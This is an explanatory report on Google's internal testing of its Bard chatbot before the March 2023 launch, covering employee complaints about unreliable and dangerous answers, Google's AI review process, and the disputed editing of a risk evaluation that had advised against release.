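# Internal testing and risk warnings before Google launched Bard

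## Bard, Google's review teams and the path to launch

Google opened its chatbot Bard, renamed Gemini in 2024, to the public on 21 March 2023, less than four months after the start-up OpenAI released ChatGPT. Before the launch, Google had its own employees test Bard, and some told colleagues that it was unreliable and sometimes dangerous. In March, two members of an internal review team wrote a risk evaluation that advised against releasing it. The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* and Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) made this public in April. According to people who spoke to the two outlets, the review team's director, Jen Gennai, changed or overruled the evaluation, and ethics staff had been told not to get in the way of the company's generative AI products. Google and Gennai dispute parts of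 that account.

To judge those claims, readers need to know who at Google could have stopped Bard and how the reporters got their information. It also helps to know why a product like Bard makes things up.

### Why chatbots produce fluent falsehoods

Bard ran on a reduced version of LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which Google had unveiled two years earlier. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It answers a question one word at a time, predicting each word from the question and the words it has already produced. In Google's launch announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) called such a model a "prediction engine" and said that Bard did not always choose the most probable word because that would make its answers unimaginative.

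That procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. A true sentence and a false one of the same form can be about equally likely as text, and the model will produce either in the same confident tone. A fluent statement that is false or has no source is usually called a hallucination. Hsiao and Collins published an example in which Bard, listing easy houseplants, gave the scientific name of the ZZ plant as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas*. The correct name is *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*, but most people looking for a houseplant would not notice the error.

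In *An important next step on our AI journey*, which announced Bard, Google's chief executive Pichai (2023) wrote that it "draws on information from the web", which suggests something close to a search. But a Google employee working on Bard later told users that it "is not looking up stuff and summarizing it for you", as quoted by Search Engine Journal. In April 2023, Pichai told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that no one in the field had solved the hallucination problem (Fortune, 2023).

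Nobody at Google disputed that Bard would make mistakes. Employees disagreed about how frequent and serious they would be, and whether guardrails (filters, further training and limits on use) and a disclaimer would make them acceptable in a public product.

### Who could review an AI product

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published its AI Principles, which set out what its AI should and should not be used for. The Responsible Innovation team, known as RESIN, was responsible for checking projects against them. Gennai founded and directed the team, which had about 30 people by January 2024, according to the WIRED article *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024). From 2022 it was part of the compliance office in global affairs, Google's legal, compliance and public policy division, which was separate from the groups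 that built the products.

The reviewers' basic tool was a risk assessment. In its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), Google defined risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers started from the "inherent" risk, before any safeguards, and matched each risk to a remedy. They also weighed the harm of *not* launching, for instance when a medical tool might help patients who had no alternative.

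Google's documents differ on how much the reviewers could decide. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, has reviewers "decide whether to pursue or not pursue" an application. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, which appears to date from 2022, lists non-approval among the possible outcomes, along with approval and approval with conditions. In the progress update for the same year, reviewers only "provide launch guidance", and the harshest outcome listed is a "more holistic rework". Dave reports that in practice the team did hold back image generators and voice synthesis systems that people could have used to make deepfakes.

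The team did not have the final say on every product, though. If a new application might affect several product areas, Google sent it for a final decision to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives from research, product and business. Google had described this arrangement six months after publishing the AI Principles. The responsible innovation team made initial assessments, a group of senior experts advised, and a council of executives handled the hardest cases, including those that affected several products.

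Bard looks like such a case. In the post that announced it, Pichai also promised new AI features in Search and a LaMDA-based service for outside developers. Gennai later told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis of Bard to "a group of senior leaders in product, research and business". This is close to Google's standard description of the council, although she did not name it in the statement Bloomberg printed. If that group was the council, the review of Bard was advisory, and the reviewers could recommend against a launch but could not prevent one.

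Marian Croak, a vice president in Google's research division, ran a separate group called Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. Tech Brew (2022) reported that Google had assembled it from five or six existing teams. The group researched fairness and safety and built tools for testing models, and product teams could ask it for advice. Under Google's published review structure, the group has no vote on launches. In January 2023 the two leaders signed a joint post in *Responsible AI* under their separate titles (Croak and Gennai, 2023).

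News reports tend to call both groups "the ethics team", which causes confusion. Bloomberg described the ethics group that Google had pledged to fortify as "disempowered and demoralized". Croak made that pledge in 2021, promising to double the AI ethics staff, but Gennai's reviewers carried out the risk evaluation of Bard.

For most products an AI Principles review was optional. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, with some exceptions:

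- research papers;
- customer deals and products at Google Cloud, which had its own process;
- research in delicate areas such as biometrics, identity features and children, which Gennai's team had to review as "sensitive topics".

Dave gives the same account and adds that every project, by contrast, had to undergo a privacy review. Google's 2022 post is consistent with this, saying only that a team "can request" a review before launch. The company changed its position within the year. In its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), Google wrote that it conducted these reviews for all generative AI projects and that the yearly total had more than doubled, to over 500.

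Gennai's team did review Bard, however, and by Google's count LaMDA had already gone through eleven AI Principles reviews by the end of 2022. The complaint in the April reports is about what happened to the result of the Bard review.

### From ChatGPT to the April reports

Google had built chatbots before Bard but had not released them to the public. It announced one, Meena, in 2020, and three people with knowledge of the process told The New York Times that the company judged it too risky to release.

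OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's management then declared a "code red", according to Tabahriti in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. In December, Gennai called her team together and suggested that faster releases might require some compromises, Bloomberg reported. Sometime after ChatGPT's release, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the executives of the Advanced Technology Review Council that Pichai was pushing hard to get the company's AI out, according to The New York Times.

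In the joint post of 11 January 2023, Croak and Gennai wrote that defining and minimising AI risks was "especially urgent" that year. The same month, a New York Times story reprinted by Khaleej Times described an internal presentation about speeding up approvals. Google had set up a fast-track review, the "Green Lane", that pushed the staff who checked technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects more quickly. The company also planned to let AI teams do some of their own reviews and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Around the end of January, Fortune (2023) relayed a CNBC report of a memo instructing one of Google's AI teams to prioritise a response to ChatGPT. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also began laying off about 12,000 people in January.

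Pichai announced Bard on 6 February, opening it to outside "trusted testers" and promising a public release "in the coming weeks". He wrote that Google would combine the testers' feedback with its own internal testing so that Bard's answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". Groundedness here means that an answer rests on traceable facts.

Business Insider reported that the employee test began on Tuesday 14 February. Companies call having staff use a product before the public does "dogfooding", from the phrase "eating your own dog food". In an email quoted by CMSWire, Pichai said he was opening Bard "for an internal dogfood to help us get it ready for launch". In the same companywide email, sent on 15 February, he asked every employee to spend two to four hours on it, according to CNBC (2023).

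Google asked employees to find and correct Bard's mistakes as they tested it. Prabhakar Raghavan, the vice president in charge of search, sent them a page of do's and don'ts and encouraged them to rewrite bad answers on subjects they knew well, CNBC reported. *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs* (Maxwell and Langley, 2023) reports that they were also asked to flag any answer that offered medical or financial advice, because a mistake there could do real damage. Some employees also used the test to vent about the layoffs, posting memes and conversations in which they had asked Bard for its opinion of the cuts. At an all-hands meeting on 2 March, executives told staff that Bard was not just about search, according to CNBC's *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023).

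The two reviewers submitted their risk evaluation in March, before Bard's launch. Neither The New York Times nor Bloomberg gives the day, but Bloomberg reports that Bard launched "shortly after" Gennai's decision on the evaluation.

On 21 March Google opened a waiting list for people in the United States and Britain. It did not disclose how many it would let in, according to *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot* (Liedtke, 2023). Bard had its own website, separate from the search engine, and a limit on the number of exchanges in each conversation. Users saw a pop-up saying that Bard was an experiment and would not always get things right. Pichai gave staff a similar warning in a memo that day, writing that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, citing CNBC).

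The New York Times published its account in the first half of April, and Bloomberg's article was out by 20 April.

### Where the accounts come from

Most of what outsiders know about the months before the launch comes from a few news organisations. Reports appeared in 2023, and in March 2025 WIRED published a long history of Google's response to ChatGPT.

| Account | Published | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
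| The New York Times | April 2023 | 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft; internal documents; a recording of Gennai |
| Bloomberg | April 2023 | 18 current and former Google workers; internal documents, including screenshots of testers' messages |
| CNBC | February and March 2023 | Emails from Pichai and Raghavan; an all-hands meeting |
| Maxwell and Langley, for Insider | February 2023 | Leaked internal messages and employees' conversations with Bard |
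| Dave, for WIRED | January 2024 | Four people familiar with the break-up of Gennai's team |
| WIRED | March 2025 | More than 50 people |

The source counts are weaker evidence than they look because they cover whole articles, not individual claims. The New York Times does not say how many of its 15 sources worked at Google and how many at Microsoft. It attributes its report that Gennai removed the advice against launching to two people. Bloomberg attributes its version to "people familiar with the matter" without saying how many.

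The emails and screenshots are a more reliable record of what people wrote at the time than anyone's memory, though reporters chose which ones to print. The recording is good evidence of what Gennai told her staff, but weaker evidence of what Walker told the council, because Gennai was recounting that meeting to people who had not been there.

The source counts also can't be added together, because the anonymous sources may overlap between outlets and some of the named ones do. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the researcher El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi appear in both April articles. (Both had left Google before March 2023, so neither was there for the risk evaluation.) If the same two people described the evaluation to The New York Times and to Bloomberg, the articles agree because they repeat the same account. The "code red" reports are more clearly repetition. A January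 2023 story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) drew on six current and former Google and Meta employees, but it credits The New York Times for the "code red", as does Tabahriti's story.

Employees who talk to reporters about their company are also not a random sample of its staff, especially in the months after mass layoffs. Some did tell Bloomberg they thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. One central fact does not depend on anonymous testimony, because Gennai confirmed to both outlets that her team had evaluated Bard's risks and that she had made changes of her own before the decision to launch.

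## What employees reported when they tested Bard

Google began a company-wide test of Bard on 14 February 2023. Pichai asked every employee to spend two to four hours on it that week, "in the spirit of an internal hackathon", a short event at which programmers set aside their usual work to concentrate on one product, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Google Bard*. Business Insider reported that thousands of people inside and outside Google were already trying Bard and sending in feedback when Pichai's memo went out. Pichai said about 80,000 employees had used Bard by its public launch, five weeks after the test began, according to Prakash (2023), *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*.

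### A test that collected corrections

Raghavan's instructions were mostly about how to write the answers. He wanted employees to replace bad answers with good ones because Bard "learns best by example". The new answers had to be in the first person, "polite, casual and approachable", and neutral in their opinions, according to 9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers*, which relays CNBC's reporting. They could not presume things about people based on race, nationality, religion, politics or similar traits, or suggest that Bard had feelings or experiences of its own.

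Goodwin reports in *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot* that employees were not to rewrite answers that gave legal, medical or financial advice, or that were hateful or abusive, but to give them a thumbs down. Raghavan offered small rewards for the work: contributors could earn a badge for their internal staff profile, and the ten most active people in the Knowledge and Information organisation would get to share their feedback with him directly.

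These rules make sense if the rewritten answers are understood as training material. Engineers can use a question and a good answer to make a language model more likely to produce similar answers. The model learns the style of the examples as well as their content, which is why Raghavan cared about tone. A thumbs down provides less information because it marks an answer as bad without supplying a better one, but that was enough for medical and financial questions. Maxwell and Langley explain that Google wanted to steer Bard away from those subjects. Careful, well-written medical advice would have trained it to give such advice.

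Raghavan told staff that taking part in the testing would "help accelerate the model's training and test its load capacity" (how much traffic the system could carry). Neither aim required deciding whether the product was fit for the public.

To decide this, a tester picks one version of the model, chooses the questions beforehand, counts the failures and compares the count with a limit the company has already agreed on. The developers must not train on those questions. If they do, the model may learn to answer them correctly without getting better at anything else, and the test will overstate the model's ability. In the staff test, by contrast, employees chose their own questions, and Google wanted them to correct bad answers so that it could use the corrections for training.

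Google later drew this distinction in *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the model family that gave Bard its new name. The report separates "development evaluations", which engineers run to improve a model, from "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the development team runs for governance and review. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes assurance evaluations as "arms-length". The evaluators share broad findings with the developers but withhold individual prompts, and they report the results to a Responsibility and Safety Council as part of the release review. Expert teams have set child safety thresholds that a model must meet before launch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* still presents development-phase safety results under their own heading.

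The February test was a development exercise under those definitions. But Google wrote them after Bard's launch, so they don't show whether Google also ran a separate release test in early 2023.

Employees could easily have thought that Google wanted their verdict on Bard as well as their corrections. In announcing Bard, Pichai had promised that testing would "make sure" its answers met a high bar. An employee who read that before being invited to test Bard might reasonably have concluded that their job was to say whether it met the bar. The message "please do not launch" is a verdict of that kind, whereas Raghavan had asked how a better reply would read.

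### What the testers wrote

Nearly all the public complaints from testers come from Bloomberg's April article. One employee concluded that Bard was "a pathological liar", and another called it "cringe-worthy". One wrote that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another said its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

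In February, an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. According to Bloomberg, many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple factual questions badly wrong.

These remarks vary in seriousness. A chatbot can be cringe-worthy without being harmful. "Pathological liar" is a blunt name for frequent hallucination. It fits a program that predicts likely words without checking them, though it implies an intent to deceive that a language model need not have. Only the landing and scuba complaints involve physical danger. Bloomberg printed both testers' judgements but not Bard's answers, so pilots and diving instructors can't check whether the advice was as bad as the testers thought. Bloomberg also doesn't say whether either tester flew or dived.

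The instructions also didn't clearly cover flying and diving. Employees were supposed to mark down answers that gave legal, medical or financial advice without correcting them, but advice on flying or diving isn't plainly any of these. A tester who knew how to land a plane was presumably meant to write out the correct procedure. The published parts of Raghavan's guidance include nothing specific for a tester who didn't know the procedure but could see that the answer looked lethal.

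WIRED's 2025 history adds recollections from former employees, which Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarises. One former employee said that early prototypes fell back on "comically bad racial stereotypes". When asked for a biography, Bard would describe anyone with an Indian name as a Bollywood actor and any man with a Chinese name as a computer scientist. Another former employee asked for a rap in the style of the hip-hop group Three 6 Mafia about throwing car batteries into the ocean. Bard's lyrics became "strangely specific" about tying people to the batteries so that they would sink and die, although the request had not mentioned killing anyone. The same person still thought Bard's answers were dumb rather than dangerous.

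That opinion can be reconciled with the murderous rap lyrics, which are unpleasant but unlikely to lead anyone to get hurt by following them. The stereotypes do harm more slowly. They are also better evidence of a defect, because the former employee who reported them described a pattern across a whole class of names. Anyone with access to the prototype could have checked for the pattern by entering fifty Indian names and counting how many it described as actors.

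The "early prototype" in these recollections may well be older than the company-wide test, since Sissie Hsiao, who led the Bard team, told WIRED that Google had given the team 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT. By mid-February, Raghavan was asking employees to avoid this fault in the answers they wrote, under his rules on presumptions about race and nationality. How far their corrections had removed it by 21 March is unknown.

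Some employees openly raised similar doubts with management. At the all-hands meeting on 2 March, one asked why Google would make search the first big use of a technology that was good at human-sounding text and poor at facts. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, replied, "Bard is not search." The article cites CNBC, which said it had obtained audio of the meeting. Krawczyk described Bard as a creative companion, but conceded that Google could not stop people from trying to use it like search.

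His concession makes it harder to defend Bard by saying that people who asked it for facts or instructions were misusing it. If users were going to treat Bard as a search engine, some of them would ask it how to do dangerous things, as the testers had. Another employee called Bard's first public demonstration, which had contained a factual error about a telescope, "demoralizing". Krawczyk replied, 19 days before the launch, that Google had not yet launched Bard and was still testing it.

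Google's leaders have made similar criticisms of the technology in milder words. In the week before the staff test began, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said that Google had hesitated to put Bard into a product because it was not "really ready", as Business Insider noted. Pichai said in October 2025 that the company's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT came out, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter, recalling in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025) that in the years after Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

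Pichai and Brin were talking about the time before Bard existed as a product, so their remarks don't confirm any particular complaint from February 2023. But their remarks make it hard to dismiss the complaints as coming from people who misunderstood the technology. It is still unclear how often Bard failed.

### How often Bard failed

Google published no error rate from the staff test, and none of the press reports contains one. Outsiders cannot calculate one because they do not know how many answers Bard gave or how many were bad.

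The 7,000 views don't measure the share of testers who agreed with the message. They amount to about nine per cent of the 80,000 testers, but a view shows only that someone opened the message or scrolled past it, and some viewers may never have tried Bard. Bloomberg's report that many agreed is better evidence, but "many" could mean fifty people or three thousand, and Bloomberg doesn't say how they expressed their agreement.

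A few alarming screenshots are weak evidence of how often Bard gave dangerous answers. Suppose each of the 80,000 employees who tested it asked 20 questions, and one answer in 10,000 was dangerous. Only the number of testers is real; the other figures are hypothetical. The test would have produced 1.6 million answers, about 160 of them dangerous, and there would be about 160 alarming screenshots if everyone who got a dangerous answer saved it. The table repeats the calculation for a much worse chatbot and a much better one.

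| Hypothetical rate of dangerous answers | Expected number in 1.6 million answers | Chance that one tester sees any in 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.6 | 0.002% |

Bloomberg quoted two testers on physically dangerous advice. Any of these chatbots could have drawn two such complaints, because even if only one answer in a million were dangerous, the chance of getting at least two in the whole test would be nearly even. Taken only as examples of bad answers, the complaints are therefore consistent both with a chatbot that often gave dangerous advice and with one that very rarely made a serious mistake.

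This doesn't make a rare failure acceptable, because the public asks many more questions than testers do. At the middle rate, a million people asking 20 questions each would receive about 2,000 dangerous answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can respond safely throughout a small beta test and still produce dangerous output once it handles billions of requests.

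The landing complaint is different because it includes the word "regularly". In the hypothetical, every question had the same small chance of going wrong, but with real models the chance varies from question to question. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, measured it separately for each question. One way to do this is to ask a model the same question many times and record the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour, which they call the question's elicitation probability. For many questions it was small but not zero, and much of the risk in a large deployment often came from the few questions where it was highest.

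If Bard regularly gave advice that would crash a plane, the question about landing one was highly likely to elicit a dangerous answer. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because the employee who asked it seems to have received such answers repeatedly. In the hypothetical test with a uniform failure rate of one in 10,000, the expected number of testers who would see at least two dangerous answers among their 20 is about 0.15, so about six in seven such tests would have no tester who saw two.

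Bard could have a high rate of dangerous answers on one question and still have a low rate overall. Suppose one question in every 5,000 was about landing a plane or something equally dangerous, and Bard got half of those dangerously wrong. That would make 160 dangerous answers in 1.6 million, the same total as before. But the two cases are very different for a company deciding whether to launch. A fault spread thinly over all questions is hard to find and remove. When the fault is concentrated in one question, every user who asks it runs a high risk, but an engineer can reproduce it in minutes, try a fix and ask again.

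The landing complaint was the easiest for Google to check, because someone could have asked Bard fifty times how to land a plane and had a pilot read the answers. The reporting does not show whether anyone did this, or whether Bard still gave the same advice on 21 March.

The claim about how often Bard gave fatal landing advice depends heavily on one adverb. Bloomberg chose that adverb when paraphrasing the tester, whose original message may have used a weaker or stronger word. The article also doesn't give the number of attempts. If the employee asked three times and got two fatal answers, the true failure rate for that question could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 100%. Any rate in that range would be alarming for landing instructions, but it would still be one person's count on one subject. The scuba tester wrote "answers" in the plural, which suggests more than one failure but doesn't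 show the rate.

Google's reviewers considered how likely and how frequent a harm was as well as its size, and very few people will ever land an aircraft on a chatbot's instructions. The scuba answers got less attention but may have been the more serious problem, because a holidaymaker could plausibly look up how deep to dive or how fast to surface and follow the advice.

### Angry testers and satisfied ones

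The test came less than a month after Alphabet began laying off about 12,000 people, and many employees connected the two. They had done so before Pichai's request. On 11 February, Business Insider's *Google workers call Bard AI announcement 'rushed', 'botched'* (2023) described a highly upvoted meme on Memegen, an internal forum, that began: "Dear Sundar, the Bard launch and the layoffs were rushed, botched, and myopic." Some of the hostility to Bard was therefore not a reaction to the results of the company-wide test.

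In one of the protest conversations that Maxwell and Langley saw, an employee asked Bard to imagine a company that had laid off 12,000 people, and whose chief executive then sent a cheerful email asking the remaining staff to play with a chatbot. The employee asked whether this was appropriate, and Bard replied that it was not. Another employee asked for a joke about Valentine's Day and the layoffs, and Bard gave one about being "single and ready to mingle". Staff also complained that the testing was extra work at a time when they felt managers were watching their performance more closely.

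A tester angry about the layoffs had a reason to look for embarrassing answers, post them where colleagues would see them, and describe them harshly. That anger may partly explain the phrase "worse than useless," but it doesn't explain what Bard wrote about scuba diving. Unless the tester misread or misreported the answer, Bard produced it, and a user with no grudge could have received the same one. Resentment probably made bad answers look more common than they were, which is another reason not to estimate Bard's failure rate from the number of complaints.

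Some of the pressures on testers worked in Bard's favor. Employees could earn Raghavan's badge by quietly correcting its mistakes. Google had also imposed community guidelines on mailing lists and internal channels where staff used to voice doubts freely, and several employees told Bloomberg that they saw this as a way of policing speech. Some criticism may therefore never have reached a message board. Good results probably went unreported more often, since an employee who got decent answers to 20 questions had little to post.

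Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had checked enough and that Bard was safer than its rivals. That was believable in February 2023, because Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was giving strange replies in long conversations just as Google's staff test began, as 9to5Google noted. Like the complaints, however, these opinions are reported without any figures, and Bloomberg doesn't say which checks the employees had in mind or how anyone had compared Bard with its rivals.

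Bard could also be safer than a rival and still give bad advice on landing a plane. The employees who praised Bard were comparing it with other chatbots, while those who wanted to stop the launch judged it by what they thought Google should release under its name. Other employees thought new technology should reach the public as soon as possible because feedback would improve it faster, so they could accept every complaint in the screenshots and still want Bard released.

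## The March 2023 risk evaluation and how it was changed

In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation of Bard that recommended blocking its release, two people familiar with the process told The New York Times. The reviewers believed that Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready, even with the safeguards Google had added.

The objection came late. Bard launched on 21 March, so Gennai must have changed the evaluation and senior leaders must have made their decision within three weeks. Blocking the launch at that point would have meant Google going back on a public promise while its rivals' chatbots were already in use.

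### From the reviewers to the senior leaders

Nobody has published the evaluation. The best guide to what it may have contained is a set of concerns about chatbots in general that Gennai's team documented before it reviewed Bard. According to The New York Times, the team thought chatbots could produce false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and enable "tech-facilitated violence" through mass harassment online.

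These harms arise in different ways. Anyone can get a false answer by accident, on the first question. Emotional attachment usually takes repeated use, and mass harassment needs a user who wants to hurt somebody. An evaluation of Bard would presumably have estimated how likely each harm was with this product, but the general list can't show that.

After the reviewers submitted their document, Gennai changed it. The two people told The New York Times that she removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. In her statement to Bloomberg, Gennai said she then "escalated the resulting analysis" to senior leaders in product, research and business, who "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

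Bloomberg's shorter account reports that Gennai overruled an evaluation that said Bard "was not ready because it could cause harm". That is a finding about the product, whereas The New York Times describes a recommendation against launching it. A director could delete the recommendation but leave the finding on the previous page, and anyone who read the whole document would still learn what the reviewers thought. Neither outlet says whether the finding stayed in the document.

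In 2024, during a backlash over Gemini, Fox Business' *Former Google employee* published a further account from an unnamed former employee, whom it described as high-level. According to this person, the reviewers said that Bard was unsafe and that Google should not turn it on, and Gennai edited their responses and sent the product up to the leadership. This agrees with The New York Times on the main points, but it is weak corroboration because the former employee could have been one of the newspaper's two sources or could have read its article a year earlier.

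The same former employee said some staff wanted to examine Bard's data sets and its embeddings (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words) because some early results were "concerning". One suggested building a tool to find out what the model had learned from its data. The employees were told no because Google was losing to ChatGPT, the former employee said. If that is right, anyone judging Bard's risks had to rely more on its answers, without much insight into where they came from.

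### The allegations and the replies

Gennai answered The New York Times by email and gave Bloomberg a statement. Google has commented several times, most recently for WIRED's 2025 history.

| Allegation | Reported by | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gennai removed the recommendation to block Bard | The New York Times, from two people | Gennai: because Bard was an experiment, it was not the reviewers' place to say whether it should proceed |
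| She played down the severity of the risks | The New York Times, from the same two people | Gennai: she "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added more risks and harms |
| She overruled the evaluation | Bloomberg, from "people familiar with the matter" | Gennai: the decision was not hers alone, and senior leaders approved the launch |
| She edited the reviewers' responses and sent Bard up despite their warnings | Fox Business, from one former employee | Gennai: Bard was a preview product, and such review steps were not typical for demos. Google: these are old claims from a single former employee and misrepresent how it launches AI products |
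| Google launched Bard against internal advice | All of the above | Google, to WIRED: no team with a role in approving or blocking launches advised against this one, and no single team was accountable |

Gennai's replies dispute less than they seem to, because in the statements these outlets printed, she doesn't deny removing the recommendation. If reviewers weren't supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, that would be a reason to remove such a recommendation.

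It is hard to establish whether reviewers had no say over experiments, but Google's published rules give Gennai some support. In its 2022 progress update, Google described reviewers as giving guidance, and the AI Principles printed there call for "testing in constrained environments". A chatbot with a waiting list and a limit on conversation length could count as such an environment.

But the update's description of the review process makes no exception for experiments. The launches that it says "entailed multiple reviews" include the AI Test Kitchen, a site where people outside Google could try experimental applications of LaMDA. So an experiment built on the same model as Bard had been reviewed more than once, although the update doesn't say whether the reviewers ruled on whether to release it. When Croak and Gennai introduced the update in January 2023, they wrote that its case studies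 covered "how we make tough decisions on what or what not to launch".

In its AI Principles, Google also promises that where there is a material risk of harm, it will proceed "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". This test applies to experiments too, so if the reviewers may not apply it, the senior leaders must. They can only do that well if the document they are given accurately describes how serious the risks are.

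Gennai's rule may have existed as an internal practice, but the public evidence for it is her own word. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive the shortcomings of new products if the company called them "experiments". If that label also stopped reviewers from recommending against a product, the people who wanted to launch it could weaken the review by choosing the label.

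The disagreement about severity is harder to judge, because both sides may be describing the same edits. Suppose the reviewers listed ten risks and rated four high, and Gennai then added three risks and lowered those four to medium. It would be true both that she added risks, as she said, and that she played down the severity of the ones the reviewers cared about most, as they said.

Because Google's definition of risk includes how often a harm occurs, an inaccurate assumption could have inflated the reviewers' ratings. Suppose, hypothetically, that they assumed ten million people would get Bard at once, when the plan was for 100,000. Correcting the figure would have cut the expected number of harmful answers by a factor of 100. Such a mistake is easy to make because Google kept the scale of the launch to itself. But the correction would not make any single harm less severe, such as an injury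 to a diver who follows bad advice. If the newspaper's sources meant severity in this narrower sense, a mistake about the size of the launch would not explain the change.

Fox Business' source, a former employee, gave a less innocent explanation: after Gennai's team moved into the compliance office, the risk assessment shifted from how a model might affect users to what risk it posed to Google's business. A serious harm to a user may pose little risk to the company if, for example, nobody connects a diving accident with a chatbot. Google's 2022 update says that reviews prioritize the effects on people and on the environment a product will operate in, but also that the new assessment framework borrowed from the company's enterprise risk management. This doesn't prove the former employee's claim, and nothing published shows that anyone rated Bard's risks by how much they threatened Google's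 business.

Google also told The New York Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates over the technology. That would mean the critics had some influence on how Bard was released, even if they lost the argument over whether to release it. This may be true of the debates that went back years at Google. The March evaluation seems unlikely to have had the same effect, because Gennai says that Bard's status as an experiment limited what the reviewers could recommend. If so, Google was already treating Bard as an experiment when they wrote the evaluation.

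### What "overruled" could mean

Bloomberg's word "overruled" could describe three different events, and the responsibility falls on different people in each.

Gennai may have read the advice, disagreed with it and used her authority as director to reject it, which is what Bloomberg's sentence literally means. Her reply that the decision was not solely hers is a good but limited answer to this reading. She could reject the recommendation on her team's behalf, but by her account the group of senior leaders made the decision to launch Bard.

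Gennai may also have edited the advice before the decision-makers read it. The New York Times and Fox Business both report that she did, and Gennai confirms part of this, saying she corrected assumptions and added risks. Her phrase "the resulting analysis" suggests that the leaders received the version with her changes.

Another possibility is that the senior leaders read the reviewers' advice and launched Bard anyway. Companies often do this, and it is proper if the people who decide also answer for the result. Gennai's statement to Bloomberg comes closest to this version, since it describes the leaders weighing an analysis of the risks and choosing a limited launch. But no account describes them reading a recommendation to block the launch. If the two people who spoke to The New York Times are right, that recommendation had been removed from the document before it reached the leaders.

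The accounts are easiest to reconcile if Gennai edited the evaluation, the leaders approved the launch based on the edited version, and Bloomberg used "overruled" as shorthand for the whole sequence. This explanation is consistent with nearly everything each side has said on the record. It doesn't settle the most important question in the dispute, which is whether her edits made the evaluation more or less accurate.

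The three events differ in kind, not just in severity. Leaders who read a warning and proceed take a risk knowingly. If someone softens the warning before it reaches them, they may take a larger risk than they realize, and they can't be blamed in the same way for misjudging it. A director's open rejection of the warning falls between these cases, because leaders may still learn that her staff disagreed and ask why.

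### Why Google's 2025 denial can be true

Google told WIRED that no team with a role in approving or blocking launches had advised against launching Bard. This does not necessarily contradict The New York Times. The two reviewers' recommendation would refute Google's statement only if their team had such a role and the recommendation counted as the team's advice, and either condition may not hold.

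If the review of Bard was advisory, the Responsible Innovation team could not block the launch and Google could leave the review out of the count, even if the team could stop other products.

The recommendation may also not have been the team's advice. Two reviewers wrote it, but their director, Gennai, decided what the team sent to the leaders. If Gennai removed the recommendation, the team as a whole never advised against the launch, even though two of its members did. On this reading, Google's denial is true partly because of the alleged edit.

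If Google's denial is accurate, no group with the power to stop Bard recommended doing so. That would include the senior leaders who approved it. It might also include the privacy reviewers, whose check was compulsory for every project, depending on whether Google counts them as having that power. Opposition to the launch would then have come from people without formal power over it, as the newspaper accounts also describe.

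Google could have told WIRED that no reviewer recommended blocking Bard, but its statement was narrower. That statement could be true even if reviewers did recommend blocking Bard, so it isn't evidence that they didn't.

The other half of the statement, that no single team was accountable, matches what Gennai told Bloomberg. Many people are involved in a large launch, and it would be unfair to hold one director accountable for all of them. But because no single team was accountable, none had to explain in writing why the reviewers' recommendation was not followed. Gennai is the only person named in the accounts in connection with how the evaluation was handled, although she said senior leaders approved the launch.

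### What outsiders still do not know

Gennai has not said whether the leaders received the original evaluation along with her revised analysis. She may have attached it, or told them in conversation that two of her reviewers opposed the launch. The leaders could also have heard about opposition from elsewhere, since thousands of employees had seen the February message asking Google not to launch. But they would have learned from that message only that some staff disliked Bard, not that the people assigned to assess its risks also opposed launching it.

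The original's assessment of likelihood and severity is also unknown. The reviewers may have run tests and recorded how often Bard gave dangerous answers, or they may have rated the risks by judgement. The charge that Gennai played down the risks is serious if the revision removed a measured failure rate. But if both versions rested on judgement, two competent people could disagree in good faith about whether a risk was high or medium.

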